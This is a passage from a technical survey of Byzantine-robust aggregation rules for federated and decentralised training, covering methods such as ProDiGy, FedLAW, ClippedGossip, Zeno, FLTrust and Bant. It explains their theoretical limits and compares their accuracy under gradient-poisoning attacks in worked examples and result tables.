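Ergisi and colleagues measured both the benefit and this limitation. Three of their ten workers were adversaries, using a published attack whose updates stay close to the honest ones. They applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each of the five older rules (the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and CenteredClip). When all workers had similar data and took one step per round, accuracy under attack was no better than guessing with any of the five. Adding momentum raised accuracy to between 48% and 55%. When workers also took ten steps before reporting, it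 reached 80% to 81%, compared with about 85% without an attack.

Plain averaging with momentum and ten local steps reached 79% accuracy against this attack, so most of the protection in that setting did not come from the aggregation rule. Very large false updates still reduced plain averaging to guessing, while the median stayed at 85%, so a robust rule is still necessary against crude attacks. When the workers' data differed strongly, the older rules reached only 11% to 25% against the attack that hides within the spread of honest updates, even with momentum or extra local steps.

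### Giving less weight to updates that are too alike

Ergisi and colleagues propose ProDiGy, which favors nearby updates, as Krum does, but also penalizes updates that are suspiciously similar. The server computes two scores for each worker and multiplies them.

A worker's proximity score is one divided by the sum of squared distances from its update to the others, leaving out the f farthest, which may be false, and the f − 1 nearest, which may come from accomplices. Its dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the updates from the worker and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the length of those updates' average. The server gives zero weight to the f workers with the lowest combined scores and averages the remaining updates in proportion to their scores. In case A the three adversaries send identical updates, so their dissimilarity score is zero and the server excludes them.

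The next table shows accuracy on the photographs with 20 workers whose data differed strongly. The hidden attack stays close to the honest updates. In the sign-flip attack, each adversary computes its gradient correctly and sends the negative. Nearest-neighbour mixing again comes before the trimmed mean.

| Share of adversaries | Hidden attack, trimmed mean | Hidden attack, ProDiGy | Sign flip, trimmed mean | Sign flip, ProDiGy |
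|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| 20% | 32% | 69% | 54% | 47% |
| 30% | 16% | 62% | 44% | 37% |

ProDiGy does far better against the hidden attack and worse against the sign flip, though the sign-flip results at 20% and 30% varied so much between the three runs that the difference there may be due to chance. In a larger test with 100 workers and 30 adversaries, where the handwriting data was divided among workers by writer, ProDiGy kept 88% accuracy under the hidden attack, while CenteredClip reached 22% and the other older rules 6% or less.

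Ergisi and colleagues explain the weakness by noting that when participants' data differ strongly, a reversed gradient can lie closer to an honest update than another honest update does. In several of their tests with momentum, plain averaging withstood the sign-flip attack best because it does not discard honest updates by mistake. ProDiGy also needs a good estimate of f and has no proof of robustness yet. Its inventors leave the search for the best attack against it to later work, so adversaries who vary their updates to avoid the similarity penalty may do better than these tests suggest.

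Robust rules may also be the wrong choice if attackers can alter only their training data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that such rules are too conservative when adversaries mislabel their examples but otherwise follow the procedure. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean* (2026) extends the argument to networks without a server. Ergisi and colleagues' results only partly support this. When data differed strongly between workers and no momentum was used, plain averaging did about as well as the median against false labels. On the handwriting task with 20 workers, however, the median was 16 points better.

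### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much weight each worker deserves. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model parameters θ and the weights wᵢ that together minimise

w₁ · f₁(θ) + w₂ · f₂(θ) + … + wₙ · fₙ(θ),

where fᵢ(θ) is the loss on worker i's data. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may differ from zero. With s = n − f, the server has to exclude f workers but can give some of the others more weight, for instance because they hold rare kinds of data.

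Each training step takes two exchanges. The workers send their gradients, and the server combines them using each worker's current weight to compute a trial model. It sends this model back, and the workers report their losses and gradients on it. The server then increases the weights of workers whose gradients point in directions that reduce the overall loss, sets all but the s largest weights to zero, and rescales the rest. It uses these new weights to take the actual step from the original model.

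Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them adversaries. On the same kind of small photographs, with data that differed moderately between workers and 40% of workers using false labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, while the best competing rule reached 62.2%. When the data differed strongly and 40% of workers sent reversed gradients, its lead was smaller, at 59.4% to 56.2%. FedLAW did no better than the strongest older rules against an attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones.

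The second exchange adds communication, but Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW reached higher accuracy than its competitors after the same number of exchanges. They also prove a separate bound for adversaries that lie about their loss as well as their gradient. They designed the method for hospitals or banks that take part in every round. Their proof requires an honest majority and weights that change more and more slowly as training goes on, so the server might react late to a partner that behaves well at first and attacks later.

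### Aggregation among neighbours

Without a server, each worker has to combine the models it receives from its neighbours, so the adversaries' weight among those neighbours matters more than their share of all workers. In ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, each worker first takes a training step with momentum and exchanges parameters with its neighbours. Worker i then updates its own parameters xᵢ by the rule

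xᵢ_new = Σ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to neighbour j, and clip shortens any difference longer than τᵢ to that length. This is CenteredClip with the worker's own model as the reference point, so a neighbour with very different parameters can pull it only a limited distance.

Let δ be the largest total weight that any honest worker gives to adversaries, and let γ measure how well the honest workers are connected, from 0 (split into separate groups) to 1 (all linked to each other). He and colleagues prove that one exchange multiplies the disagreement among honest workers by at most about 1 − γ + c · √δ, where c is a constant. This bound guarantees that the workers move closer together only if γ is larger than c · √δ, so a badly connected network can fail with very few adversaries. In simulations, the error of ClippedGossip grew almost in proportion to δ/γ²,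 while the median and the trimmed mean had large errors even in well-connected networks with few adversaries.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, object that the proof of ClippedGossip relies on a value of the limit τᵢ that no worker could compute, because the worker would need to know which of its neighbours are honest. The ClippedGossip paper also offers a practical rule for choosing τᵢ, but the proof does not cover it. In CG+, the method Gaucher and colleagues propose, each worker sets the limit from the distances it can measure between its own parameters and its neighbours'.

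There is also a proven limit on how many adversarial neighbours a worker can have. It depends on the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest part of the network, which is zero if that part splits into separate pieces. If all honest workers are linked to one another, μ equals the number of honest workers. When each honest worker may have b adversarial neighbours, no method can guarantee an improvement in every network unless μ is greater than 2b. CG+ comes close to this limit, with a guarantee that holds when μ is greater than 2b + 2.

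With 20 honest workers all linked to one another, μ is 20. No method can then be guaranteed to withstand ten adversaries, and CG+ is guaranteed to withstand eight. Gaucher and colleagues also analysed a method that discards the most distant neighbours instead of clipping them, and their guarantee for it covers only two. If everyone is connected, the condition requires honest workers to outnumber adversaries by more than two to one, so the limit is one third of all workers instead of one half. The limit is lower because adversaries can send different messages to different workers and drive them apart.

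Sparse networks do much worse. If the same 20 workers form a ring, μ is only about 0.1, and the guarantee does not cover even one adversarial neighbour. A particular network may tolerate more adversaries than the general limit, since the proof shows only that some network with the same connectivity fails. If all workers can reach one another directly, they can also use a secure broadcast, a protocol that ensures everyone receives the same message from a given sender. An adversary can then still send a false update, but it must send the same one to every worker.

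## Why comparison among updates fails at half

Once adversaries make up half of the workers, they can send exactly what honest workers would send if the true gradient were different. The server then cannot determine from the updates alone which half is honest.

### Two explanations for the same updates

Suppose five of ten workers send 1.0 and the other five send −1.0. Perhaps the first five are honest and the true gradient is 1.0, or perhaps the other five are honest and it is −1.0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its rule returns the same result y.

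If y is 1.0, the result is perfect under one explanation and wrong by 2 under the other. If y is 0, it is wrong by 1 under both, and the model stays where it is. No choice of y does better than this in the worse case. When the two groups send a and b,

|y − a| + |y − b| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more. The same holds for updates with many parameters if distances replace the absolute values. Adversaries choose how far apart a and b are, so the error has no upper limit.

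Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use the same symmetry to explain why nobody can recover an average from data when half of it is false. The argument holds however much computing power the server has. Choosing between the explanations at random doesn't help, because the expected error is still at least half the gap under one of them. Records of earlier rounds don't help if the adversaries act throughout like honest workers with different data. For example, they could compute real gradients on mislabelled photographs, and their updates would stay consistent with one another for the whole run.

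Honest updates normally vary, so five identical numbers might look suspicious. ProDiGy's similarity penalty relies on this, but adversaries can copy the variation too. If the honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, the adversaries can send the same five numbers with a minus sign, and the two groups then look equally natural.

The limit also applies above half, even if the server knows exactly how many adversaries there are. Suppose it knows that six of ten workers are adversaries and sees six updates of −1.0 against four of 1.0. It could trust the smaller group. To prevent this, one adversary sends 1.0 like the honest workers, which makes the split five against five. Either group could now contain the four honest workers and one adversary.

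With a larger majority, adversaries can invent more false gradients. If only two workers in ten are honest, the eight adversaries can form four pairs, with each pair reporting a different false gradient. The server then sees five pairs, and picking one at random gives the right answer one time in five.

In fully connected networks without a server, the limit falls from half to one third, and the proof is similar. Gaucher and colleagues use three groups of equal size, two honest and one adversarial. Each honest group sees the other two and cannot tell which is honest.

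### Case B under robust rules

In case B, the honest workers sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and six adversaries each sent −1.0. The correct answer is 1.0. The next table gives the result of each rule.

| Rule | Result in case B |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | −0.29 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | −0.38 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | −0.55 |
| Trimmed mean, four from each end | −1.0 |
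| Median or geometric median | −1.0 |
| Krum | −1.0 |
| MultiKrum, expecting three adversaries and keeping seven updates | −0.74 |
| CenteredClip, three passes from 1.0, radius 0.3 | 0.61 |

Every robust rule except CenteredClip does worse than the plain mean, and the trimmed mean gets worse the more it trims. When the server trims three values from each end, it discards three false values but also 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. It then averages −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 and 0.8.

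Chen, Su and Xu point out that if more than half of the values lie in some interval, the median must lie there too. This keeps the median near the honest values in case A, where the majority is honest, but makes it fail in case B by keeping it at −1.0. Krum also fails in case B. If it counts six neighbours, each adversary has five other adversaries at distance zero and scores 3.24, while the best honest worker scores 10.02.

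A robust rule can therefore help a majority of adversaries. With the plain mean, the four honest workers still cancel much of the false signal, so the model moves in the wrong direction at a fifth of the speed it would with the median. The mean is still not a defence, because a single adversary can control it by sending a very large number. But in any round where most workers are adversaries sending updates of normal size, an operator who chose the median for safety is worse off than with the mean.

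CenteredClip does better at first because it starts from an earlier result, which was correct in this example, but this only delays the failure. If the workers send the same ten numbers every round and each round starts from the previous result, the output turns negative in the fifth round and eventually settles at −0.8.

### How the error grows before half

The same reasoning explains why the robustness coefficient κ cannot fall below f/(n − 2f), even when honest workers are a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced this coefficient and proved the bound by giving two explanations for the same set of updates.

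In the earlier example, seven of ten workers send 0 and three send 1. A rule that tolerates three adversaries must return exactly 0, in case the three who sent 1 are lying. But the adversaries may instead be three of the workers who sent 0. The honest updates are then four zeros and three ones, with an average of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 9/49, and κ must be at least 9/12, or 0.75.

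With four adversaries, six workers send 0 and four send 1. Under the second explanation, only two honest workers sent 0, so the honest average is 2/3 and κ must be at least 2. With five adversaries, the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, so no κ is large enough.

| Adversaries among ten workers | n − 2f | Lowest possible κ | Worst-case error, in standard deviations of the honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
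| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0 | none | no limit |

If each adversary cancels out one honest worker, n − 2f honest workers are left. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) use the same number in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. They prove that an algorithm can come within a distance ε of the model that best suits the honest workers only if any n − f workers and any n − 2f of those workers would choose models within ε of each other. If this condition holds, an algorithm exists that comes within 2ε.

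In case A, if the goal for each honest worker is a model as close as possible to its own number, the best model for a group is the average of the group's numbers. All seven honest workers average 1.0, but the lowest four average 0.9, so ε must be at least 0.1. The condition therefore requires redundancy, meaning that a small part of the honest group must be enough to find nearly the right answer. Training on shared public data can provide this redundancy if each worker processes enough of it, but training on private data often cannot.

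### Different data lower the limit further

The bound on κ compares a rule's error with the spread of the honest updates, so it usefully limits the error only if that spread is limited. Many proofs assume that the spread never exceeds a fixed value G², however bad the current model is. Under that assumption, the breakdown point, the share of adversaries at which the error no longer has a limit, stays at one half.

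The assumption fails even for simple models. Suppose two honest workers train a model with one parameter θ. One has an example whose loss is lowest at θ = 0 and has gradient θ. The other has an example whose loss doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the spread grow with the gradient. Their condition for the h honest workers is

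(1/h) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the average of the honest gradients. G measures how much honest workers still disagree when their average gradient is zero, and B measures how quickly the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets larger. In the example with two workers, the variance always equals the square of the average gradient, so G is 0 and B is 1.

They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

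f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

| B | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.41 | 25% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 9% |

The proof divides the workers into three groups. With ten workers, three of them adversaries, three workers report a loss that rises steeply on either side of 0, and another three report an equally steep loss around a distant value z. Either of these groups may be the adversaries. The remaining four are honest, but their loss is almost flat, so their gradients are close to zero and hardly affect which model is best. The server has to choose between 0 and z with three workers on each side, the same tie as before, even though 70% of the workers are honest.

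B in this example follows from the honest gradients. Three of them equal g and four are close to zero, so their average is 3g/7 and their variance is 12g²/49. The variance is 4/3 times the square of the average, so B² is 4/3 and the breakdown point is 1/(2 + 4/3), or 30%.

Below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error in the loss is proportional to

G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

With three adversaries among ten workers, the fraction is 0.75 if B is 0 and 3 if B is 1, so a moderate difference in data makes the bound four times as large.

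An experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* is consistent with this account. Ten honest workers trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, and each worker had images of only one digit. Between one and nine adversaries sent reversed gradients. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Krum. All four combinations failed once adversaries exceeded a quarter of the workers. This shows that common rules can fail far below half, but it doesn't confirm the formula exactly, because B is difficult to measure for a real data set and another rule might have tolerated more adversaries.

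Accuracy drops before training fails. *Fixing by Mixing* reports a test with 17 workers, 4 of them adversaries, under five kinds of attack. The digit images differed strongly from worker to worker. Without an attack, the model reached 98% accuracy. Under the most damaging attack on each rule, accuracy was 10% with Krum, 19% with the median, 27% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the geometric median. Nearest-neighbour mixing raised these figures to between 70% and 79%, still at least 19 points below the accuracy without an attack.

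The guarantees for practical rules are weaker still. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that training converges to a bounded error if κ · B² is below 1. For the trimmed mean with three adversaries among ten workers, the proven upper bound on κ is 7.9, so the guarantee covers only values of B below about 0.36, though the rule may work for larger values.

### A short list instead of one answer

If honest workers are a minority, the server can sometimes narrow the possibilities to a few, but it cannot find a single reliable answer. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The idea dates from 2008, and Charikar and colleagues showed that it works in high dimensions even when most of the data is false. They write α for the honest share, which is 0.4 in case B.

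A server that knows α can look for groups of at least four workers whose updates roughly agree, since the honest workers must form such a group. Ten workers can contain at most two separate groups of four. In case B the groups average −1.0 and 1.0, so the server's list of averages has two entries, one of which is correct. Adding more adversaries makes the list longer, and it can reach about ten entries if 10% of workers are honest, but the method is still useful.

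Finding the groups is harder when each update has many parameters, because there are too many possible groups to check. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues first gives each data point its own estimate of the answer and requires all the estimates to lie within one small ellipse. False points can influence the honest estimates only by changing the ellipse's shape. If some points stretch it too much, the algorithm removes them as outliers and starts again. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster, and returns one candidate per cluster.

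To choose from the list, the server needs information that adversaries cannot influence. Charikar and colleagues propose the semi-verified model, which adds a few verified data points. In case B, suppose the server computes one gradient on a small batch of its own data and gets 0.7. This is 0.3 away from the candidate 1.0 and 1.7 away from −1.0, so the server picks 1.0. The result is more accurate than the server's own gradient, so the workers' updates were useful even though most were false.

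The server needs very little trusted data to make such a choice, since the number of verified points required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Conversely, if three verified points would be enough to learn the answer, the server can build a list of candidates from untrusted data alone. It repeatedly draws three points at random, treats them as verified, and adds the resulting answer to the list. With α = 0.4, all three points are honest with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so a correct answer should appear about once in 16 attempts.

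### How accurate the list can be

Even the best candidate on a short list may be inaccurate, because adversaries can send false updates that are close to the honest ones. Suppose three of the adversaries in case B send 0.3 instead of −1.0. If the server groups these with the four honest values, the group's average falls from 1.0 to 0.7. This matches the server's own gradient of 0.7, so the wrong value would appear to be correct.

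For honest data with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, Charikar and colleagues guarantee a candidate within a distance proportional to

σ · √(ln(2/α)/α).

*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) improves this to σ · √ln(1/α) if the honest data rarely contain extreme values, as with a bell curve. At an honest share of 1%, the two formulas give about 23σ and 2.1σ, ignoring constant factors. The paper proves that the second formula is the best possible for bell-curve data. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the error often has to grow without limit as the honest share approaches zero.

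A longer list can be more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that for bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1, a list of about

exp(C · ln²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates can contain one within any chosen distance ε of the truth, where C is a constant. They also prove that no method can manage with a much shorter list. The length doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it rises steeply with accuracy, since halving ε raises it to the fourth power. Choosing from the list takes a number of trusted points proportional to ln L/ε², where L is the list's length.

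For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, long lists help much less. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) proves that with (1/α)^k candidates the error can still be as large as a constant times

σ/(α · √(k · ln(1/α))),

where σ is now the noise in the measurements. With an honest share of 10%, going from 100 candidates to 100 million only halves this bound.

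### Why lists are hard to use for neural networks

Researchers have made list-decoding much faster. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) aims for scalable algorithms and lists crowdsourcing, where most respondents may be unreliable, as one use. But the guarantees require more workers than parameters, and a large neural network has far more parameters than a training run has workers.

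The guarantee of Charikar and colleagues for averages requires at least d/α data points, where d is the number of parameters. If each update counts as one point, the model with 1.3 million parameters mentioned earlier would need 3.25 million updates per round at α = 0.4, and the 72-billion-parameter model would need 180 billion. Workers could send many separate gradients instead of one average, but this would multiply the communication that most systems are designed to reduce. The more accurate method of Chen, Compton and colleagues needs even more data, in an amount that grows as a power of d.

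A server might instead try to produce a list of finished models. For this, Charikar and colleagues assume that each data point's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. Their more general result drops it, but they acknowledge that even for a simple linear classifier, the result allows so much error that a model with all its parameters set to zero would satisfy it.

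Listing candidate gradients in every round avoids the problem of convexity, because estimating an average is always a convex problem. But the server would have to choose one candidate before the next round. If it kept both candidates each time, it would have two models after one round and more than a million after 20. Any error in the chosen candidate would also carry over from round to round, as do the small shifts that adversaries use against robust rules.

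Honest workers can also differ enough to form separate clusters. If people who type in Welsh form one, a server that picks a single candidate would ignore either them or everyone else. The trusted data would determine which group the model learns from, so they would have to represent all the honest workers. A server that has such data in every round can also use them to score each worker's update without making a list of candidates.

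## Scoring updates against trusted data

A server that holds a few hundred trusted examples can use them to test each worker's update separately. An update's score then depends only on the update, the current model and the trusted examples. In case B, each of the six updates of −1.0 scores as badly as it would if it were the only one, so the method doesn't need an honest majority.

### Testing whether the loss falls

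Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server try out each update on its own copy of the model. If ℓ(x) is the average loss of a model with parameters x on a small batch of trusted examples, an update u gets the score

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − γ · u) − ρ · ‖u‖².

The first two terms measure how far the loss falls if the server takes a step with this update alone. The last term penalizes size, since a large false update does more harm if the server accepts it. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. Some open training runs for language models also score updates by their effect on the loss.

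Suppose the gradient on the trusted data is 0.9. For a short step, the loss falls by about 0.9 · γ · u, so a larger positive update scores higher, since the penalty is small enough to ignore here. In case B, the updates rank 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, followed by the six false values. If the server discards six updates, the average is the correct 1.0. If it is set up for only three adversaries and discards three updates, three false values remain and the average is 0.14. Zeno therefore tolerates a majority of adversaries, but the server must know an upper limit on their number.

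Setting b too high also has a cost. The convergence theorem of Xie and colleagues contains a noise term proportional to

(b − f + 1)(n − f)/(n − b)².

With 20 workers and 12 adversaries, this increases 20-fold, from 0.125 to 2.5, if the server discards 16 updates instead of 12.

The server draws a new trusted batch after the updates have arrived, so adversaries cannot tailor their updates to it. Xie and colleagues report that, in tests with 20 workers on small photographs, Zeno trained better than the median or Krum when adversaries outnumbered honest workers, although each trusted batch had only four images. According to their theory, one trusted example per round would be enough, and the server's work would then grow with n · d, as it does for the median.

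In *Bant* (AAAI 2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted batch after a step as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, although the server has used the same batch to choose the step. Suppose two updates have no real effect, but each appears to lower or raise the loss by 0.1 with equal probability on any one example. If the server picks the update that looks better on a single example, it will measure an average improvement of 0.05 where there is none.

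The objection appears correct, and it especially undermines the claim about a single example. A ranking based on one example could be mostly due to chance, and the theorem would not show this. Zeno may still work well in practice, but its proof does not justify using such a small batch.

### Comparing updates with a reference gradient

The server can also compute a gradient on its trusted data and compare the workers' updates with it. In the method Xinyang Cao and Lifeng Lai proposed in 2019, the server filters out updates that are too far from this noisy reference. If the reference is 0.9 and the server accepts updates within 0.45 of it, all the honest updates in cases A and B pass and all the false ones fail, so the accepted updates average 1.0 in both cases.

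Adversaries who know the threshold can send updates just inside it. If the six in case B send 0.5, the server accepts all ten updates and the average is 0.7. The model still moves in the right direction, because no accepted update can be far from the reference. A narrower threshold would limit the damage further but would also exclude honest updates, starting with 1.3. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) notes that Cao and Lai proved convergence for strongly convex losses, a condition that excludes neural networks.

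FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao, Minghong Fang and colleagues published in 2021, compares directions instead of distances. (Two of its authors, Cao and Gong, later devised the attack with fake workers described earlier.) In each round, the server computes a reference update g₀ on its trusted data and gives worker i the trust score

sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Clipping at zero excludes every update that points away from the reference. The server then rescales the remaining updates to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a large one, and takes their weighted average:

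Σ sᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

With a reference update of 0.9, FLTrust returns 0.9 whether there are three adversaries or six. The honest updates are all positive, so each has a cosine of 1 with the reference and is rescaled to 0.9. The false updates have a cosine of −1 and get no weight.

With one parameter, FLTrust can only return the reference value or leave the model unchanged, but with more parameters the workers can correct the reference. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0) and the server's small sample gives (0.8, 0.6). If the only participants are four honest workers who each send (1, 0), each gets a score of 0.8 and the result is (1, 0), which is more accurate than the reference.

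Adversaries can exploit the same error in the reference. If six of them send (0, 1), the cosine between their update and the reference is 0.6, and the result becomes (0.47, 0.53). The model makes less than half the progress it should and moves sideways slightly more than it moves forward. FLTrust therefore limits the effect of an adversarial majority but does not eliminate it, and the limit depends on how accurate the reference is.

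### Reputations that can turn negative

Instead of discarding bad updates, Regatti and colleagues try to make use of them. Each worker i has a reputation qᵢ, which starts at zero and may become negative, and the server takes the step

x_new = x − γ · (q₁ · g₁ + q₂ · g₂ + … + qₙ · gₙ).

In ByGARS++, the faster of their two versions, the server revises the reputations in every round by the rule

qᵢ_new = (1 − α) · qᵢ + α · ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩.

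The inner product ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ is positive if the update gᵢ points roughly the same way as the trusted gradient g₀ and negative if it points the opposite way. An adversary that always reverses its gradient gets a negative reputation, and multiplying its update by that reputation restores the correct direction.

In case B with a trusted gradient of 0.9, the four honest workers' reputations would settle at 0.72, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.17, and each adversary's at −0.9. The resulting step would be in the right direction, but 59% of it would come from the six adversaries.

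The slower version, ByGARS, revises the reputations several times before each real step. The server tries a step with the current reputations, computes the trusted gradient at the resulting point and adjusts the reputations to lower the loss. Regatti and colleagues did this three times per round.

The experiments used eight workers and 250 trusted examples. Even when all eight workers reversed their gradients, both versions trained a photograph classifier about as well as without an attack. Both versions also coped with seven adversaries using five different attacks at once.

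ByGARS and ByGARS++ both had trouble with the A Little Is Enough attack, which keeps false updates within the normal spread of honest ones. When four of the eight workers were adversaries, ByGARS became less accurate and ByGARS++ failed on both image tasks. A reversed update is easy to identify by comparing it with a trusted gradient, but an update with a small bias looks much like an honest one.

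The method also depends on adversaries behaving consistently. The proof assumes that each one multiplies its correct gradient by a random factor whose distribution never changes. An adversary could instead behave honestly at first, gain a good reputation and then reverse its updates. ByGARS++ would react slowly because α shrinks during training, which makes reputations change ever more slowly. These tests didn't include such an attack.

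### Bant

Bant combines Zeno's test of the loss with weights that change gradually. For each worker, the server computes the drop in trusted loss that the worker's update alone would produce,

Δᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − γ · gᵢ),

and sets the worker's weight in round t to

wᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · wᵢ(t − 1) + β · max(0, Δᵢ) / Σⱼ max(0, Δⱼ).

All weights start at 1/n, and the parameter β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly they change. Some memory of earlier rounds is useful because even an honest gradient from a random batch can occasionally raise the loss. But memory also lets an adversary keep weight from those rounds, so the server leaves out any update that raises the trusted loss in the current round. If every update raises it, the model does not change.

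In case B, let the trusted gradient again be 0.9 and let β be 0.5, the value that Molodtsov and colleagues used. In the first round the adversaries still have 30% of the total weight, but the server ignores their updates and the result is 0.72. If everyone keeps sending the same updates, the result rises to 0.88 in the second round and 0.96 in the third. Unlike Zeno, Bant does not require knowing how many adversaries there are.

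Molodtsov and colleagues prove that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is on average at most

(4 · E₀/(γ · T)) · n/(β · G) + 6 · L · γ · σ² + 3 · δ₁ + 4 · ζ(N).

If this average is small, the model has usually been near a point where the loss is flat. E₀ is how far the trusted loss starts above its minimum, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and σ² is the variance of honest gradients due to random batches. G is the smallest number of honest workers in any round.

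The factor n/G comes from Bant's averaging. Ignoring the memory term, Bant weights each update in proportion to its benefit, so the weighted average benefit is at least as large as the plain average over all n workers. In the worst case, adversaries contribute nothing to the plain average, which is then G/n of the honest workers' average. The first term in the bound therefore needs up to n/G times as many rounds to shrink to a given size. This factor is 1.4 in case A, 2.5 in case B and 10 if only one worker in ten is honest. With β = 0.5, the memory term doubles it. The bound still holds when most workers are adversarial, but training can be slower.

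Running more rounds does not reduce the last two terms. ζ(N) is the error from having only N trusted examples, and it falls roughly as 1/N. δ₁ measures how much workers' data differ and remains even if N is very large.

The proof assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. AutoBant, a second method in the same paper, removes this restriction. Its server searches for the weights that give the lowest loss on the trusted data after the joint step. AutoBant's bound has no factor n/G, and its noise term shrinks as the number of honest workers grows. However, the bound assumes that the server finds the best weights exactly.

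### Results with a majority of adversaries

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Ten workers had 5,000 images each, the server had 500 trusted ones, and training lasted 200 rounds. The accuracies below come from a longer version of the paper, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025). The CenteredClip column includes nearest-neighbour mixing.

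| Attack and share of adversaries | Plain averaging | CenteredClip | Zeno, b = 3 | FLTrust | Bant | AutoBant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| False labels, 50% | 20.7% | 88.7% | 15.6% | 69.4% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Reversed gradients, 60% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| Random gradients, 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 84.6% | 89.8% |
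| A Little Is Enough, 40% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Inner product manipulation, 50% | 83.2% | 92.3% | 10.0% | 51.9% | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Inner product manipulation, 70% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 72.5% | 66.6% |

In inner product manipulation, each adversary sends the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5. When half of the workers do this, the mean of all updates is a quarter of the honest gradient and still points in the same direction. The mean reverses direction only when the share of adversaries passes two thirds, which explains why plain averaging worked at 50% and failed at 70%. At 50%, Bant was less accurate than plain averaging. It also lost almost four points of accuracy when there was no attack.

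The comparison is unfair to Zeno, which requires the number of discarded updates, b, to be at least the number of adversaries. The server discarded three updates, but every attack in the table involved at least four adversaries.

FLTrust's results are harder to explain. Molodtsov and colleagues say that it relies on an honest majority, but these results do not show that. Its formula does not compare workers with one another, and a reversed gradient should have a negative cosine and so get no weight. Its low accuracy without an attack suggests that the reference update was poor in this setting. The workers went through all their data once before reporting, and 500 images may be too few for a good comparison with such long updates.

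A second experiment used electrocardiograms (heart recordings) from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The 100 trusted recordings came from a separate public data set. The next table shows results for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each figure is the geometric mean of the share of sick patients that the model detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears.

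| Attack and share of adversaries | Plain averaging | Zeno, b = 2 | Zeno, b = 3 | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
| False labels, 60% | 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Random gradients, 60% | 0.348 | 0.163 | 0.954 | 0.617 | 0.948 |
| A Little Is Enough, 40% | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Inner product manipulation, 80% | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.945 | 0.061 | 0.946 |

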